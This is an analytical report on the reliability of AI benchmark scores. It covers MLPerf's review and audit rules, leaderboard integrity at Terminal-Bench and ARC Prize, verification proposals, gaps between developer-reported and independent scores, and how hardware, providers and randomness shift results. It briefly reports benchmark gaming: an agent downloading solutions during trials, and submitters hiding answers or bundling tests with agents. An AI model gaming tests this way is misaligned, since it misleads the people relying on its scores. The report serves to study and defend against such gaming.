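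The competitors then checked one another's work. Half an hour after the deadline, they received a summary of the results, and they could inspect all the code. Each company had to review at least one other entry and had a week to file objections, citing the lines of code and the rule they broke. If a company didn't fix a confirmed problem in time, the review committee could ask it to withdraw the entry or move it to the open division. MLCommons published all the results together, less than four weeks after the deadline.

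Every submitter had a seat on that committee. If the members could not agree, each company had one vote, even on its own entry. MLCommons says this system works by balancing interests, not by avoiding conflicts of interest. A company that breaks the rules gains an unfair advantage over its rivals, so they have a reason to look for violations.

Some entries also go through an audit. Jiang's *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines* (2022) describes how the auditor either gets remote access to the machine or watches a shared screen and tells the company's staff what to type. The audit takes between four hours and several days. The auditor checks that the hardware and software match the company's description, chooses which tests to repeat, and compares the results with the submitted ones. By convention, a difference of more than 2% matters.

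The auditor can also check for cheating, such as a system that returns answers stored from an earlier run instead of computing them. The auditor can ask the company to damage the model slightly, for example by removing a layer. A system that computes its answers will then run about as fast as before but give much worse ones. An auditor of AI agents could do something similar by changing a task so that its published solution no longer works.

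Two other MLPerf rules would be useful for AI models. A company can submit results for hardware that it isn't selling yet, but it must test the hardware again once it is available. If it doesn't, or if the new result is worse by more than noise can explain, MLCommons marks the first result invalid. AI developers could publish scores for unreleased checkpoints on the same condition. The second rule, in MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines*, forbids companies from comparing MLPerf results with results produced under different rules. Any comparison must also state any differences in version, division or verification by MLCommons. AI developers follow no common rule like this in the tables they publish when they launch a model.

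MLPerf also shows that competitors can agree on a shared method, which is the first step for AI companies in the May 2026 proposal for central testing. But agreement takes time. MLPerf's schedule for adding a benchmark starts 28 weeks before the submission deadline, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 in less time than that. AI companies would have to start work on the next test while still using the current one, as MLPerf's working groups do.

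### What AI leaderboards accept

Terminal-Bench has tightened its rules in response to violations. In September 2025, the company OpenBlock Labs submitted what looked like the top score, from an agent named OB-1. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) explains that the company had set a limit of 30 minutes for every task, although most tasks allowed only five, which gave OB-1 extra time on 75 of the 80 tasks. The Terminal-Bench team believed this was an honest mistake and withheld the score until OpenBlock reran the test. With the correct limits, OB-1 still came first.

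Other cases were more serious. OpenBlock also submitted a version of OB-1 with encrypted solutions hidden in its program file. Terminal-Bench removed it from the leaderboard, and OpenBlock apologised publicly. QuantFlow's agent, Pilot, came with the tests for each task, which QuantFlow said it had included by accident. ForgeCode's agent had downloaded solutions from the internet in several trials.

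An agent that finds a shortcut by itself loses only that trial, but if the submitter altered the benchmark or gave the agent answers, the team takes down the whole entry.

Submitters to Terminal-Bench 2.1 generally can't edit or delete a run once they have entered it, but Harbor's instructions don't require them to upload every run. A company could run the benchmark several times and submit only the luckiest result.

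The ARC Prize Foundation, which publishes puzzles that test reasoning on unfamiliar problems, is stricter. It counts a score as verified only if the score comes from its own process and a hidden set of puzzles. It also has a community leaderboard, where people can enter a new method if they publish the code. But the *ARC AGI Community Leaderboard* calls self-reported scores "untrustworthy by design", and the foundation collects them without displaying them. The foundation accepts outsiders' methods but does the scoring itself, so in practice this is central evaluation.

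Some of its older results help explain the policy. According to ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*, icecuber, a program that won an earlier competition, scored 39% on public puzzles and 17% on a set kept mostly private. Another entrant's system scored 42% and 43% on the same two sets, so the second set was not harder for every system. Rerunning icecuber on the public puzzles would probably have produced the same 39%.

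### Evidence packages and occasional reruns

Rerunning every submission would cost almost as much as central testing. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, September 2026) proposes rerunning only 2%. Each developer would submit its scores with an evidence package containing the model's settings, the random seeds, confidence intervals and a contamination check for each benchmark. An independent evaluator would review every package, and another would repeat the sampled tests. If the evaluators disagreed with the developer, a governing body would decide.

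If each submission has a 2% chance of a rerun, independently of the others, a developer that makes 20 submissions has a

1 − 0.98²⁰ = 0.33

or 33% chance that an evaluator will repeat at least one. This is a real deterrent to a company that exaggerates all its scores. But if it exaggerates only one of the 20, the chance that the evaluator picks that one is still 2%. Even if a rerun always exposed the exaggeration, cheating would pay on average unless getting caught cost at least 50 times as much as the company stood to gain.

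Raza and colleagues would improve these odds by choosing at least one submission from every organisation in each cycle. If a company makes 20 submissions and one is chosen at random, a single exaggerated score has a 5% chance of being rerun. But one rerun per organisation would amount to 5% of all submissions if every organisation made 20, and would stay within 2% only if organisations averaged at least 50 per cycle. Any remaining reruns would focus on scores near certain safety limits, such as the rate at which an agent takes unsafe actions, so an ordinary coding score would be less likely to be rerun.

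A rerun also has to be precise enough to expose an exaggeration. The proposal would flag a new result that falls outside the developer's reported confidence interval. This is too lenient, because the interval includes uncertainty from the choice of tasks, and a rerun uses the same tasks. For 500 tasks with five trials each and Miller's even spread of difficulty, the 95% interval extends 3.0 points either side of the score, but a difference of 2.3 points is already evidence of a discrepancy. If a developer added 3 points to its score, the proposed rule would fail to flag it about half the time. If the developer published the best of ten equally good checkpoints, the rule would flag the score only about 3.5% of the time, compared with 1% for an honest score.

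Reruns are best at catching invented scores, large gains from undisclosed retries, and settings that differ from the ones the developer reported. They don't catch an unfair advantage that is built into the system. OB-1 had solutions hidden in its program file, so it would have done just as well on a rerun, as would a model that had memorised the answers in training. To catch these cases, an evaluator needs to inspect the agent or give it new tasks.

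The evidence package might help with contamination, but the developer would run the check, and outsiders usually can't see the training data. Raza and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards reduce the conflict of interest but don't eliminate it. They have not yet tested the framework in practice.

### Spreading the work among many parties

Some researchers want to remove the need to trust any single tester. *DEP* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can keep a benchmark's answers and scoring program on a remote server. A developer's software downloads the questions, runs the model, sends back the model's answers and receives a score, without seeing the correct answers. By February 2026 the team had adapted more than 60 benchmarks to it. In a study with eight participants, preparing a benchmark took three minutes if someone had already adapted it, and 45 minutes if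 the participant wrote a new script.

Hiding the answers makes contamination less likely, although a developer could save the questions and work out the answers itself. The server also can't verify which model wrote the answers or how many attempts the developer discarded. DEP can't yet test agents that interact with other software in complex ways, which rules out benchmarks like Terminal-Bench.

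*Toward Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Yang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) presents CoEvalChain, a system that divides the testing among many evaluators. To prevent copying, each evaluator first publishes a coded version of its score that it can't change later, and reveals the score only after everyone has done the same. The system then discards outliers and combines the remaining scores. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (Pardasani and Singh, 2026) suggests a similar step for AI models that grade other models' answers, in which the grader commits to a score before it learns which model wrote the answer.

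Yang and colleagues compared CoEvalChain with repeated central runs on 25 combinations of model and benchmark. CoEvalChain's scores varied less from round to round in 22 of them, but were sometimes quite different from the central scores. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the model Qwen3-14B averaged 43.5% with CoEvalChain and 54.7% in the central runs. CoEvalChain's evaluators used varied hardware and settings, so the two averages come from different test conditions.

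The central scores also varied more than they should have. On GPQA Diamond, the standard deviation for Qwen3-14B was 4.25 points in the central runs and 0.92 with CoEvalChain. Yang and colleagues write that each central score was itself an average of ten runs. With 198 questions and a score near 60%, luck in ten independent runs should produce a standard deviation of at most

√( 0.6 × 0.4 / 1,980 ) = 0.011, or 1.1 points.

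Either something else changed between the central runs, or the 4.25 figure describes single runs. In both cases, the comparison is weak evidence that using many evaluators makes scores steadier.

CoEvalChain is also vulnerable to collusion. In a simulation, Yang and colleagues replaced 10% of the reports on one model with the same inflated score. This raised the model's combined score from 71.9 to 72.7, enough to overtake a rival model at 72.5. When half the reports were false, the filter removed most of the honest ones.

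### Who enforces the rules

Someone still has to decide what counts as a violation and remove entries that break the rules. At Terminal-Bench the benchmark's team does this, relying partly on the community to spot cheating after publication. The team therefore needs much of the independence and expertise that people want from a central evaluator. It has less testing to do than a central evaluator would, but depends more on what submitters choose to show it.

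MLCommons has competitors enforce the rules on one another, which they may not always want to do. It pairs companies with similar numbers of results to review each other, so two companies could agree to be lenient. Any other submitter can still object, and with 23 companies in a round, it would be hard to persuade them all not to. A few leading AI developers could reach such an agreement more easily. Outsiders would struggle to notice, because the committee's discussions and votes are confidential.

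AI companies may also refuse to let rivals inspect their software. Google, for example, might not want to show OpenAI the code of its internal Antigravity scaffold. Companies would more readily accept an independent auditor under a confidentiality agreement, as in MLPerf's audits.

The records can be incomplete. Terminal-Bench's step-by-step records don't show runs that a company never uploaded. MLPerf has a similar gap, because a company can see its rivals' results and then withdraw some or all of its own before publication. Requiring developers to register every run before it starts would make it harder to hide bad results. But a developer that tests a model on its own servers could still do unregistered practice runs, and register a run only once it knew roughly what the score would be.

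## How far self-reported scores differ from independent ones

How much checking is worth paying for depends on how wrong self-reported scores usually are. The most direct way to measure this is to compare developers' own scores with independent scores for the same models on the same benchmarks. The developers' scores are 0.7 points higher on average in a small collection of such pairs from Epoch AI, and 5 points higher in a much larger one.

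### Eight models on GPQA Diamond

Epoch AI took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers and compared the model's published score on GPQA Diamond with its own. It subtracted its own score from the published one and divided the difference by its own standard error to get z. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the two scores differed only by chance. By convention, a difference is significant if p is below 0.05, which here means z is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

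| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Standard error | z | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 | −0.06 | 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
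| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 | 0.15 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 | −1.00 | 0.32 |

All eight p-values are far above 0.05, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. But the test could detect only large exaggerations. The standard errors average 2.7 points, so a score typically had to be more than 5 points off to count as significant.

The standard error is also larger than it should be for this purpose. Both testers used the same 198 questions, so only luck in the trials matters. Epoch AI ran most models 16 times on this benchmark, which limits the trial luck on its side to a standard error of at most

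√( 0.25 / (198 × 16) ) = 0.009, or 0.9 points.

Meta's score for Llama 4 Maverick was 2.8 points higher than Epoch AI's. If Meta also averaged 16 runs, that difference is significant, because a gap of 2.5 points would be enough. But a score from a single run could easily be 3 points too high by luck, so the gap is evidence against Meta's score only if Meta averaged many runs.

Six of the eight published scores were higher than Epoch AI's, and across all eight models they averaged 0.66 points higher. One of the two lower scores, for Mistral Large, came from a third party. Mistral had published no GPQA score of its own, so Epoch AI used a figure that Mistral had endorsed. Without it, the average difference rises to 1.1 points, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 2.1. Seven models is a small sample, but this is some evidence that developers' scores tend to be slightly high.

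Epoch AI's scores may also be slightly too low because Epoch AI gives no credit for answers in the wrong format. Under this rule, an older model, Yi-34B-Chat, scored 15%, while random guessing would get about 25%. A developer that knows how its model formats answers can avoid losing points this way.

The comparison also leaves out at least one large gap. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured 55%, with a standard error of 3 points. That gives a z-score of 3.3, far beyond the threshold. The comparison didn't include this model because Epoch AI used a later one, Opus 4.1, to represent Anthropic.

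### 194 pairs on 15 benchmarks

The larger collection is *Close, But How Close?* (2026), from SPAR, a fellowship programme for research on AI safety. Sam Donahue, a SPAR fellow, wanted to know how far Chinese models were behind American ones. In March 2026 the collection held 194 matched pairs of scores on 15 benchmarks. The developers' scores were on average 5.0 points higher than the independent ones, with a 95% interval from 3.51 to 6.55.

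According to SPAR's *How We Built This*, Donahue started with 5,031 scores from Artificial Analysis, 353 from Epoch AI and 2,315 from a website that collects developers' announcements. Most dropped out because no other source had a score for the same model on the same benchmark. The sources also name models differently, so Donahue used a language model to match their entries.

Donahue then sorted the pairs into tiers. In a Gold pair, the model, the benchmark and the test method all match. In a Silver pair, one of these is uncertain. In a Bronze pair, the two testers are known to have used different methods. If Bronze pairs count towards the 5.0 points, that figure mixes the effect of the method with any exaggeration. Donahue describes the 194 pairs as having passed all three checks, which would exclude Bronze, but the stated rule discards a pair only if the model or benchmark differs. The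 question can't be settled from the website, which refers readers to a full paper for the statistical analysis.

The interval itself holds a clue. If the 194 pairs are independent, its width implies that the gaps have a standard deviation of about

(6.55 − 3.51) / (2 × 1.96) × √194 = 10.8 points.

Chance alone would rarely spread the gaps so widely. On a test the size of GPQA Diamond, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of at most 5 points, although it can reach 13 on AIME, which has 30 problems. Many of the gaps must reflect different settings, different versions of a model, matching errors or real exaggeration, and the average gap can't distinguish these causes.

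Donahue's worked example adds to the doubt. MiMo-V2-Flash scored 83.7% on GPQA Diamond according to its developer and 83.5% according to Artificial Analysis. Donahue calls this 0.2-point gap typical of the average excess, but the average is 25 times as large. Both numbers could be right if most gaps are tiny and a few are very large, and Donahue does report that the gaps are skewed towards high values. The average would then be a poor guide to an ordinary self-reported score. Donahue's own audit also found 27 problems with the method, including a bias towards the reasoning versions of models and arbitrary cut-offs for outliers.

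The project found no significant difference between US and Chinese developers. *About This Project* (Donahue, 2026) gives a p-value of 0.13, while the project's home page gives 0.29. Neither is close to 0.05, but the gaps between self-reported and independent scores vary so much that, even with 97 pairs from each country, the test would probably miss a difference of 2 points. The result is a good reason not to single out Chinese developers, but it doesn't establish that the two groups are equally accurate.

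Donahue's average and Epoch AI's are compatible because GPQA Diamond needs no scaffold or execution environment, so two testers have fewer ways to run it differently. The 5.0-point difference is a good reason not to compare a developer's score directly with an independent one, but it is a poor estimate of how much developers exaggerate.

LLM Stats, the website that supplied most of Donahue's self-reported scores, compared developers' claims about 49 coding models with other evidence, which included users' votes as well as verified benchmarks. Its *Coding claims vs hard evidence* finds a correlation of 0.79, so models with high self-reported scores tend to do well on the other evidence too. The correlation doesn't show whether self-reported scores are too high overall, because it would still be 0.79 if every developer added 5 points.

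### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

The best-known gap is on FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems that typically take a specialist hours to solve. When OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said on a livestream that o3 could solve over 25% of them. Other models solved about 2%. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*, Epoch AI, which created the benchmark with OpenAI's funding, tested the newly released version of o3 and published a score of about 10% on April 18, 2025.

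The gap is too large to be due to chance, but several things had changed between the two tests, including the model. OpenAI explained that it had tuned the released o3 for speed (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"*). The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the earlier version on its own puzzles, confirmed that the released one was a different model.

OpenAI had also let o3 use more computing power on each problem. Chen said on the livestream that the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings". Epoch AI added that OpenAI might have used a stronger scaffold.

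The questions differed too. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI had used an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas its own test used 290. If the larger set contained the smaller one, this can't explain the whole gap. A model that solved 25% of the 180 problems, or 45, would still score 15.5% (45/290) on the larger set if it failed every added problem. The rest of the gap must then come from the model, the computing or the scaffold. Epoch AI could test only the released version, so it couldn't determine how much each contributed.

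OpenAI probably didn't invent its 25% score for o3. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* notes that the company's December results also included a lower score, which matched Epoch AI's later result. But people repeated the higher score, which came from a system that customers couldn't use when o3 was released. A rule like MLPerf's for unreleased hardware would have required OpenAI to retest o3 at release.

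Scores from that period are no longer comparable with current ones. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version of the benchmark after finding errors in 42% of the problems (*FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*). It corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338. The hardest 43 form Tier 4. OpenAI's September 2026 launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 97.6% on that tier, which leaves almost no room to measure further progress. Epoch AI's Tom Adamczewski and the mathematician Thomas Bloom have since built a harder test from 68 problems that nobody had solved as of August 2026. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 3% on it with a budget of $300 per problem.

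### Matched pairs from late 2026

Artificial Analysis (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra soon after its launch and published Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores for three recent models. Vellum, a software company, republishes Anthropic's no-tools results for Humanity's Last Exam, and Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* lists independent results.

| Model and benchmark | Developer's score | Independent score | Difference | Conditions of the independent test |
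|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9 | 56 | +1.9 | Run in Codex |
| GPT-6 Astra, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9 | 59 | −1.1 | Run for the Intelligence Index |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 37.3 | 37 | +0.3 | Run in Codex |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 55.8 | 52 | +3.8 | Run for the Intelligence Index; Anthropic used Claude Code |
| Claude Opus 5, Humanity's Last Exam | 56.6 | 54.9 | +1.7 | Text-only questions |

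None of these differences is good evidence of exaggeration. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has only 66 tasks, so if both testers ran five trials per task and the tasks are spread as in Miller's example, a difference would need to exceed about 6 points to be statistically significant. For GPT-6 Astra, even the direction of the difference depends on which of Artificial Analysis' two results the reader uses.

On Humanity's Last Exam, Artificial Analysis leaves out 342 questions that include images. If Anthropic used all 2,500 questions, Opus 5 would need to have got 67% of those 342 right for them to explain the whole 1.7-point difference. The difference could also be due to chance. Artificial Analysis' own results for another model, Claude Fable 5, rose by 2.5 points, from 53% at launch to 55.5% on the current leaderboard.

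OpenAI's scores have one built-in upward bias. The company tests each model at several levels of reasoning effort and publishes the highest score, a practice it discloses under its results. If five levels were equally good, and OpenAI ran five trials per task at each, the highest score on 66 tasks would be about 2.6 points too high on average. The real bias is probably smaller, because more effort usually helps and the top level would often score highest anyway.

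Even small differences between self-reported and independent scores can change which model looks better. On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, OpenAI reported 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra and 72.7% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis measured 68% for Astra and 72% for Sol, which reverses their order.

Other scores that look comparable come, or probably come, from different versions of a test. OpenAI reported 41.4% for GPT-6 Astra on AutomationBench, a test of routine business tasks, and Artificial Analysis reported 69%. Artificial Analysis had built its own version of the test, so the 28-point difference doesn't mean that OpenAI understated its model's performance. OpenAI's launch table also lists a score of 61.2 for GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, while Artificial Analysis gave 53. The gap is even larger for a competitor's model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, at 65.7 against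 53, so the likely explanation is that the index had changed. Software that matches scores by name could easily count either case as a developer's error.

### When a gap is evidence of inflation

A self-reported score is inflated if repeating the test the developer describes would give a lower score, by more than chance would explain. A self-reported score and an independent one can differ and both be correct if the testers used different models, tasks or settings. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. With the benchmark's standard harness, the model scored 62.7% (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*). OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that it had used its own harness, which changes two settings. The 37-point gap is therefore not evidence of inflation, but a reader who misses the footnote could badly misjudge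 the model's lead.

A single evaluator can produce a gap that large. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* recounts that Anthropic's safety filters stopped Claude Fable 5 from answering many science questions. Vals AI measured 93.18% on GPQA Diamond when an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the blocked questions, and 55.56% when Vals AI counted them as failures. The first score is what a customer gets with the fallback turned on, and the second is what Fable 5 achieves by itself.

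Epoch AI believes that different test settings explain the 10-point gap between its score for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Anthropic's, but it can't identify which settings, because testers often don't publish their prompts and temperatures. The explanation is plausible, since Anthropic's score for Opus 4.1 was within 2 points of Epoch AI's. But outsiders can confirm it only if they know the settings, so a developer that wants such explanations accepted should publish enough detail for someone else to repeat the test.

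A close match between self-reported and independent scores doesn't prove that a developer was honest, since a rerun can't show whether the model learned the answers in training. Testing the model on questions that the developer has never seen is a better check, and FrontierMath makes this possible. Before the June 2026 revision, OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, with their solutions, and Epoch AI kept the other 20 to itself. Across two runs reported in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems at least once. It solved five of the 20 that OpenAI had not seen (25%) and three of the 28 that OpenAI had (11%). A model trained on the known solutions should have done better on the 28, but eight solved problems are too few to rule out such training.

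## How hardware, model access and chance change a score

An agent needs enough memory, enough time and a working connection to the company that runs its model. If any of these falls short, the agent can fail a task it could have solved, so two careful testers can get different scores for the same model. In February 2026 Anthropic published measurements of the effect of memory, after noticing that its own scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard.

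### Memory limits

Anthropic ran the benchmark with Kubernetes, a program that manages containers across many machines. Container errors caused up to 6% of tasks to fail, mostly for reasons unrelated to the model's ability.

Container software reserves a guaranteed allocation of memory for each container and shuts the container down if its memory use reaches a separate kill limit. Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends one figure for each task, and Anthropic had used that figure for both settings, which left no room for brief spikes. Suppose the figure is 4 gigabytes and the agent usually needs 3.5. If it briefly reaches 4.1 while installing a program, the container shuts down and the trial fails, even if the machine has plenty of free memory. The official leaderboard used a service that let containers exceed the figure temporarily.

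Anthropic then ran the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks under six configurations, from strict enforcement of the recommended resource limits to no limit. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% under strict enforcement to 2.1% when containers could use three times the recommended resources, and to 0.5% with no limit. Scores didn't change significantly up to three times the recommended amount (p = 0.40), because most of the agents that crashed would have failed anyway.

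Between three times the recommended amount and no limit, errors fell by another 1.6 points, but the score rose by almost 4. Even if every trial saved from a crash had succeeded, that would explain less than half of the rise. Anthropic attributes the rest to agents trying approaches that need a lot of memory, such as installing large packages or running demanding tests. The score was 6 points higher with no limit than under strict enforcement (p < 0.01).

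In one task, bn-fit-modify, the agent has to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how several variables depend on one another. Some models begin by installing the standard Python packages for data science. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models do the mathematics with Python's built-in tools, which takes much less memory. A tight limit therefore favours models that write memory-efficient code, while a generous one helps those that use large packages. Even if a central evaluator gives every model the same limit, its choice of limit influences which models do better.

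The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each and varied the memory. With five times the baseline, the score was 1.54 points higher. With Miller's even spread of difficulty, luck in the trials gives that difference a standard error of

√( 2 × (1/6) / 2,270 ) = 0.012, or 1.2 points.

The 1.54 points could therefore be due to chance, although the score did rise steadily with memory.

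More hardware can also make an agent fail. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how Z.ai, which develops the GLM models, repaired the Terminal-Bench 2.0 containers. In one task, the agent's software was compiling so many files in parallel that it ran out of memory, so Z.ai limited the number of processors visible to it. Claude Code had also been crashing because a small program was missing, and Z.ai installed it. Z.ai reports that the container repairs alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%.

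### Time limits and slow connections

Anthropic found the same pattern in several Claude models but did not rigorously test other companies' models. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) at Amazon Web Services did so in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*. They used their own scaffold to run 13 closed models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, first within the benchmark's limits and then without its memory and time limits. They ran all 89 tasks five times under each condition.

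| Model | Score with limits | Score without limits | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 75.1 | 80.7 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.9 | 83.1 | 9.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1 | 76.0 | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 62.7 | 74.6 | 11.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41.8 | 42.5 | 0.7 |

Gupta and colleagues put the usual gain from removing the limits at 5 to 10 points. Across all 13 models, the gain averaged 5.6 points and ranged from 0.7 to 11.9, so no fixed amount converts a score with the limits into a score without them. Gemini 3.1 Pro led GPT-5.2 by 9.4 points with the limits and by only 1.4 without them. Most of the gains came from a few tasks on which agents repeatedly ran out of time.

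Alibaba ran its Qwen models without limits for its published scores, while the other developers in the comparison kept the limits. When Gupta and colleagues ran Qwen3.6 27B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 without limits, Qwen scored 56.0% and Sonnet 74.2%, although their published scores are nearly equal, at 59.3% and 59.1%. Some of Sonnet's improvement came from Gupta and colleagues' scaffold, since Sonnet scored 64.7% on it even with the limits.

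On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of failed trials had run out of time. The share ranged from 18% with Google's Gemini CLI to 68% with Claude Code. They then gave some agents up to 32 times as long. GPT-5.4 had scored about 20 points higher with Codex than with Terminus-2 at the standard limit, but the extra time closed most of that gap. A reader who saw only the standard scores might have concluded that Terminus-2 made the model less capable, when it was mainly slower.

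The clock also runs while the agent waits for the model's server. If an agent makes 100 requests and each takes five seconds longer than usual, it loses more than eight minutes. Gupta and colleagues found in their logs that slow responses and repeated requests used up time the agent needed for the task. Running several tasks on one machine caused further delays because the tasks shared a network connection and almost all of them had to download software. Anthropic noticed that its scores varied with the time of day, probably because the servers were busier at some hours, but it has not measured this effect.

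Terminal-Bench 4.0's eight-hour limit should make short delays matter less, although agents may also make more requests on longer tasks.

Testers also have to decide what to do with trials that break down for technical reasons. Buchanan and colleagues left out these trials, about 27% of the total, when they analysed why agents fail. Gupta and colleagues count every breakdown as a failure. Epoch AI normally makes sure no errors remain before it publishes a score. This choice can change a score more than the memory limit does. If a model would solve 70% of tasks but 27% of its trials break down at random, it scores 70% when the tester leaves those trials out and 51% when they count as failures.

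### Which company runs the model

Testers can often choose between inference providers for open-weight models. Epoch AI ran several of these models on GPQA Diamond through different providers, four times each, and kept everything else the same. Scores differed between providers for every model.

Some providers returned empty answers or stopped partway through. Others capped answers at a shorter length than they advertised. The final answer to a GPQA Diamond question is a single letter, but a reasoning model may write thousands of words before giving it, and a truncated answer counts as wrong. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens for some questions, and Epoch AI had to drop providers that didn't allow that many.

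Other providers rejected requests because too many had arrived at once. Epoch AI retried each question up to three times and marked it wrong if the retries failed, so this experiment shows larger differences than its normal procedure would.

A provider can also ignore a setting without returning an error. Epoch AI reached Amazon's Bedrock service through OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many providers. The reasoning effort setting did not get through, so gpt-oss did equally well at low, medium and high effort. A tester who ran only the high setting would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

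Testers may not get the model they asked for. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replaced a model without notice, and that OpenRouter could by default serve versions with different precision under one name. To save money, a provider can quantize a model, which means storing the numbers that make it up with fewer digits. This can make the model less accurate. The operators of the French government's public site for comparing chatbots try to avoid heavily quantized models, but say they can't always see or control what a provider serves (*compar:IA* (2026)).

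Testers can look for such changes if they have their own copy of the model. *DiFR* (2025) presents a method that compares a provider's output, token by token, with what a trusted copy would have produced. Its developers sent 2,000 prompts to each of five public services that offered Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Three diverged more than the other two from the full-precision copy. Quantization could explain this, but so could a harmless difference in how a service formats the conversation. The method requires the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on Claude or GPT.

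Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, has published a tool for checking other providers of these models. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* gives the scores from the company's own service and the settings used, so that customers can run the same tests elsewhere. The reference score on the 2025 AIME is 98.4%, averaged over 32 attempts. A provider that scores far below that is probably running the model incorrectly.

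### How software talks to the model

Even with the right model on a reliable server, the programming interface can lower a score. Many providers offer a copy of OpenAI's older interface, Chat Completions, so that testers can use one program for many models. But the standard version doesn't send a model's earlier reasoning back to it. After each action, the agent has a record of what it did but not of its reasoning, so it may have to work out its plan again.

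MiniMax (2025) tested its M2 model with and without its earlier reasoning. On τ²-bench, a successor to the customer service test TAU-bench, the model scored 87 with the reasoning and 64 without it. The difference was 12.6 points on BrowseComp but only 2.2 on SWE-bench Verified. MiniMax was promoting its own service and didn't say how many trials it ran, but chance is unlikely to explain the 23-point gap on τ²-bench.

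OpenAI's *Migrate to the Responses API* reports a 3% improvement on SWE-bench from its newer interface, with the same prompt and setup. OpenAI doesn't specify whether this means 3 percentage points or 3% of the score. For a model that scores 75%, 3% of the score would be a gain of about 2.2 points.

The effect can be much larger in puzzles where the agent has to learn the rules as it goes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public puzzles rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and summarised old parts of the conversation instead of deleting them.

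Some developers leave out details that outsiders need to reproduce a score. OpenAI published scores for gpt-oss-20b with tools but did not disclose the tools or the scaffold. Mavrin (2026), in *In harmony with gpt-oss*, had to work out which tools the model had learned to use by seeing which ones it tried to call when the prompt listed none. He also wrote a scaffold that used the model's own message format, without the conversion that Chat Completions requires. The model then scored 60.4% on SWE-bench Verified at high reasoning effort, against OpenAI's published 60.7%. Mavrin describes this as the first independent reproduction.

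Moving to a newer interface doesn't solve the problem permanently. From GPT-6.2 onwards, OpenAI's Responses API drops a model's earlier reasoning if the software calling it edits an earlier part of the conversation. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* warns that this can make answers worse. An evaluator whose scaffold rewrites old messages to save space could therefore get a lower score than before the change. Kapoor and colleagues had a more obvious failure when OpenAI removed a setting from o3 and o4-mini and broke several of their scaffolds.

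### How much one run differs from the next

Two runs of the same setup can give different scores. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, using SWE-bench Verified with three open-weight models and two scaffolds. They tested each model at its recommended temperature and at zero, which made 12 combinations, and ran all 500 tasks ten times for each combination, for a total of 60,000 trials.

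The gap between the best and worst of the ten runs was between 2.2 and 6.0 points. These are extremes, and two runs picked at random would usually be closer. The standard deviation of a single run's score was between 0.7 and 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. Miller's even spread of tasks predicts

√( (1/6) / 500 ) = 0.018, or 1.8 points,

which matches the most variable combination. Calculations that assume this spread will therefore tend to overstate the luck in a SWE-bench Verified score.

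The scores varied about as much as before at a temperature of zero, even though a model then always picks the most likely next token and every run should be identical. Servers process requests in groups and split the arithmetic between chips, which introduces tiny rounding differences. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks.

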